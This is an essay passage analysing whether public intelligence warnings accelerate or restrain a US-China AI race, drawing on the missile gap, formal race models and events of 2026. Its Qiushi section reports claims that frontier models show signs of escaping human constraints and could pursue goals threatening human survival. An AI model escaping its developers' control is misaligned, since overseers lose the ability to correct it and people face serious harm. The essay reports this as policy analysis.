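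Judged by the four premises, the missile gap is weaker evidence for acceleration than it first appears. Leaked and exaggerated figures made the Soviet Union look stronger. Eisenhower did not fully believe them, but he still expanded his missile plans under pressure from Congress, so a warning can affect policy through voters and legislators even if the president is unconvinced. It is harder to show that belief in the gap caused the buildup. The Atlas and Polaris missile programmes had begun before Sputnik. Kennedy asked Congress for faster production in March 1961, weeks after McNamara's briefing, and the force kept growing long after the September estimate. By the mid-1960s the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A mistake that officials had corrected in 1961 cannot be the only reason for missiles they ordered later. The Air Force also wanted them,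 and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence.

The Soviet Union eventually responded, and passed the American total around 1970. The correction may have prompted this response as much as the original error did. Gilpatric had publicly revealed how few missiles Khrushchev had. The next spring, Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and historians count the exposed imbalance among his reasons. Publishing an accurate judgment that a rival is behind can also lead that rival to take risks.

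### Race models and the value of information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that better information about rivals can make a race to develop new technology more dangerous. Economists would normally expect better information to help, and in most models of races to build more of an existing weapon, states that know each other's strength are less likely to blunder into war.

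In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology such as advanced AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and uses the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

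For each team, winning without a disaster is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them. Losing to a safe rival is therefore nearly as good as winning when enmity is 0.2, and no better than a disaster when enmity is 1.

The model compares teams that know nothing about capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the results are:

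| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 1 | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader's equals its lead, up to 1; the laggard's is 0 | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability cannot tell whether reducing safety would decide the race, and at these settings it isn't worth the danger. A team that knows only that it is weak gives up some safety for a better chance of winning. When both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose and abandons safety altogether. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

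Publishing capabilities therefore helps if one side is far ahead and hurts if the race is close. In this example, the harm outweighs the benefit on average. But in the same model, publication can be safer than private knowledge when there is less enmity and a smaller range of capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of victory at a decisiveness of 1, and a 65% chance at 6. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, luck matters so much that a state gains little by cutting corners, and the benefit of revealing a large lead outweighs the harm of revealing a small one.

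In a model where the loser of an AI race can also cause a disaster, as a country with the second-best AI presumably could, the race is more dangerous. Each side controls only part of the total risk, so it has less reason to reduce it.

An accurate public judgment about a rival brings both sides closer to full knowledge of capabilities. In this model, the effect depends on how close the race is and how decisive a small lead would be. A judgment about the technology could also affect the race, because Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect fast progress probably also think the race is decisive. If so, the agencies' phrase "not years, it is months" could encourage risk-taking even though they named no country. This is an inference from the model that nobody has tested on real governments.

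Both models assume that the information is correct, but in 1958 it was wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and creates more danger than if it knew the truth. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a trailing state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, as long as the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state is fairly weak.

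Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to the missile gap. They argue that the Soviet Union hoped to persuade the Americans that racing was futile, but that the plan backfired because Moscow boasted without offering proof. If Moscow had been able to prove it had a large lead, they think, Washington might not have taken the risky course. This is hard to accept because the model treats a state's capability as fixed, while the United States was much richer than the Soviet Union and could increase its capability by spending more. Proof of a large Soviet lead would more likely have frightened Congress into spending more. The same objection applies to AI, where a government that learns it is behind can buy more chips.

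### The argument that warnings slow a race

Supporters of public warnings hope for the opposite effect. The economics writer Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, put a popular version bluntly when he wrote that China needs to be made "properly scared". Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The technology endangers the country that builds it as well as that country's rivals.
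2. A public judgment convinces leaders on both sides of this.
3. Because the judgment is public, each side knows that the other has heard it and takes it seriously.
4. Leaders can then justify controls to their own companies and voters, and propose talks without looking weak.
5. Each side can check what the other is doing well enough to risk holding back.

The third premise describes common knowledge, which requires people to know a fact and also know that others know it. Suppose that American and Chinese officials all fear losing control of an AI model, but each group thinks the other is reckless. Both will race only because they expect the other to. Secret reports about the danger would not help, since the officials already know about it. They need a reason to think that the other side is worried too. A warning that both sides publicly accept can provide one and raise their confidence above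 the two-thirds needed in the earlier example.

A government also has a reason to exaggerate. It would gain if its rival slowed down while it carried on, so it might issue the same warning even if it didn't believe it. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a Western warning is meant to make them hesitate, as American officials could about a Chinese one. A warning is more believable if the government issuing it also gives something up. In June 2026, American controls took Anthropic's two newest models offline. This was certainly a sacrifice, but the order was aimed at foreign nationals, so in Beijing it probably looked like an attempt to keep the technology from others.

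Who issues a warning also matters. China's Foreign Ministry regards the Five Eyes as an espionage network, and its spokesperson Mao Ning called it "ironic" that such an organisation should accuse China of spying (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Beijing might find the same warning easier to accept from the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from every UN region. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, published in July, which found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

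Checking what the other side is doing is the hardest part. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but satellites cannot show whether a company has tested a model properly before using it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. That secrecy would also leave governments in a fast race with less reliable information about each other when they most needed it.

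### What followed the warnings of 2026

Several events in 2026 fit one argument or the other. For most of them, the order of events or the statements of the people involved give some indication of whether an intelligence judgment was the cause:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection with a public judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 June | US executive order and memorandum on AI and security | None with the June statement, which came later |
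| 23 June | Representative Garbarino warns about China | He cited the June statement, but already held the view |
| 9 September | China rejects the distillation advisory | Direct reply |
| 25 September | US and China announce an AI dialogue and incident channel | Followed both judgments; no sign that either caused it |
| October | China proposes export controls on AI | Possibly a response to American pressure |
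| 4 November | China protests at a British judgment about Chinese hacking | Direct reply |
| 16 November | *Qiushi* essay on losing control of AI | Followed; warnings from AI researchers are a likelier influence |

The argument that public judgments speed up an AI race looks strongest in the American reaction to the June statement. The six agency heads made a forecast about the technology and named no country, but the next day Congressman Andrew Garbarino treated it as evidence about China. He said the statement underscored what industry had told his committee. By his account to CyberScoop, industry had said that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from matching American frontier AI.

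AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks that July, so Garbarino's "months" was about right and his "weeks" was too short. Neither figure was in the agencies' statement. His committee had also heard this claim before, so the statement gave him an occasion to repeat a view he already held and lent it some authority. He made a fairly mild recommendation, that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure use advanced American models to find flaws in their systems before adversaries did. He did not ask AI companies to build faster or take more risks.

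The main American policies of that month came before the statement, so they cannot have been responses to it. Tanner and colleagues report that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A memorandum three days later promotes the use of AI by the national security agencies and directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Two of the agencies behind the June statement, the NSA and CISA, had roles under the executive order. The statement and the order may therefore have come from the same worries inside the government, which would make it look as if one caused the other.

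Trump's remarks point to a weakness in the acceleration argument. In September he refused to put "brakes" on AI because, he said, "we're leading China by a lot", as Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. Garbarino wanted urgency because, in his view, China had almost caught up. Their estimates of the gap were opposite, yet both concluded that America should press ahead. If people reach that conclusion whatever the estimate, the estimate probably isn't their reason for it.

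### How China responded

China does not seem to have replied publicly to the June statement. It did reply to the September advisory, in which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. Mao Ning, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called on Washington to stop its unfounded accusations and smears, and said that China's AI came from self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that she did not answer any of the allegations about particular companies or dispute the account of how they had hidden their requests.

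The commerce ministry promised countermeasures, and in October China proposed its own export controls on AI technology, including tools that find software flaws. These may have been the promised countermeasures, but they would also have made sense without the advisory, since such tools are useful to China's enemies. Nothing published so far shows which reason mattered more.

The two governments still talked after the accusation. Less than three weeks after the advisory, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for dealing with serious incidents. The governments did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*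 (CBS News, 2026) reports that both sides confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The evidence does not support crediting the year's warnings with these talks. By the time China rejected the advisory, The Next Web had reported that the leaders were expected to discuss AI governance that month. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the summit, Xi proposed to "continue" the dialogue, which implies that it had begun earlier. Neither government has publicly named an intelligence judgment as a reason for the talks.

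The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's published record of the meeting adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. The two governments therefore accepted a limit on one use of AI while continuing to compete over the technology, and supporters of both the acceleration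 and restraint arguments could cite Bessent's interview.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the year's strongest Chinese warning about AI. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, according to the essay, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website ran a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), which repeats the warning word for word. This suggests the wording was deliberate.

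Qing Yuan also claims that criminals used AI in 2026 for automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world, but the essay names no city and cites no investigation. The claim has the same fault as the June statement and much the same message.

It is less clear what the essay means for policy. Articles in *Qiushi* generally serve as political guidelines for the party, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this one the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. But jacquesthibs points out that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down.

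Qing Yuan blames part of the problem on "individual countries" that treat AI as a security matter, impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan argues that these practices have lowered trust between major powers and blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment, and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. This proposal is far from a treaty on frontier models, but the essay suggests that at least some people in the party accept the first premise of the restraint argument, that AI could endanger the country that builds it.

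The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that warnings from Anthropic's researchers that AI could escape control drew attention in China in September, when policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks. There is no sign that the policymakers learned of these risks from Western intelligence agencies, and the June statement was only about hacking.

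*Qiushi* had also published a much more competitive warning that April. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, describes a long article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the great-power technology contest among six threats to China. Chen said the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare. The article was a public judgment like those Western intelligence agencies issue, and American officials could read it as a reason to hurry. Foreign readers could therefore find evidence for both arguments in the same journal within seven months.

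### Judgments about a rival and about a technology

China's reactions in 2026 suggest that a rival government's response to a judgment depends heavily on whom the judgment names. In November Britain's NCSC reportedly judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao said this would damage trust and harm Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She also called the cyber risks of AI "a common challenge facing all countries" and asked for new rules under the United Nations. She accepted much of what Western agencies say about the technology, even while rejecting the judgment about China.

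A government can agree with a warning that accuses nobody, but it has to deny an accusation or lose face. This favours using judgments about the technology, rather than accusations, to open talks. But three cases are far too few to establish a rule, and China's silence in June could mean only that no journalist asked.

A public judgment that a rival is weaker or less committed than people feared can also restrain the government whose agencies wrote it. In December 2007 American intelligence agencies publicly concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. President George W. Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. The estimate also made it harder to win support for sanctions. An openly supported correction of the missile estimates in 1960 might have had a similar restraining effect.

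Technology judgments can also speed up a race. A warning that AI will transform hacking can convince leaders both that the danger is greater and that winning is worth more. In the earlier example, the shared danger made racing alone worth 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. If the warning also convinced leaders that winning was worth 2 more, racing alone would be worth 5 and they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

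Whether a public judgment is more likely to speed up an AI race or slow it down depends on the kind of danger it describes. If an AI model might escape its developer's control, having the most advanced model offers no protection and may be the greatest risk, so both sides have something to gain from caution. If the danger is that adversaries will use AI to break into a country's networks, getting better AI first looks like the remedy. The June statement warned of the second kind of danger and told its readers to adopt AI themselves.
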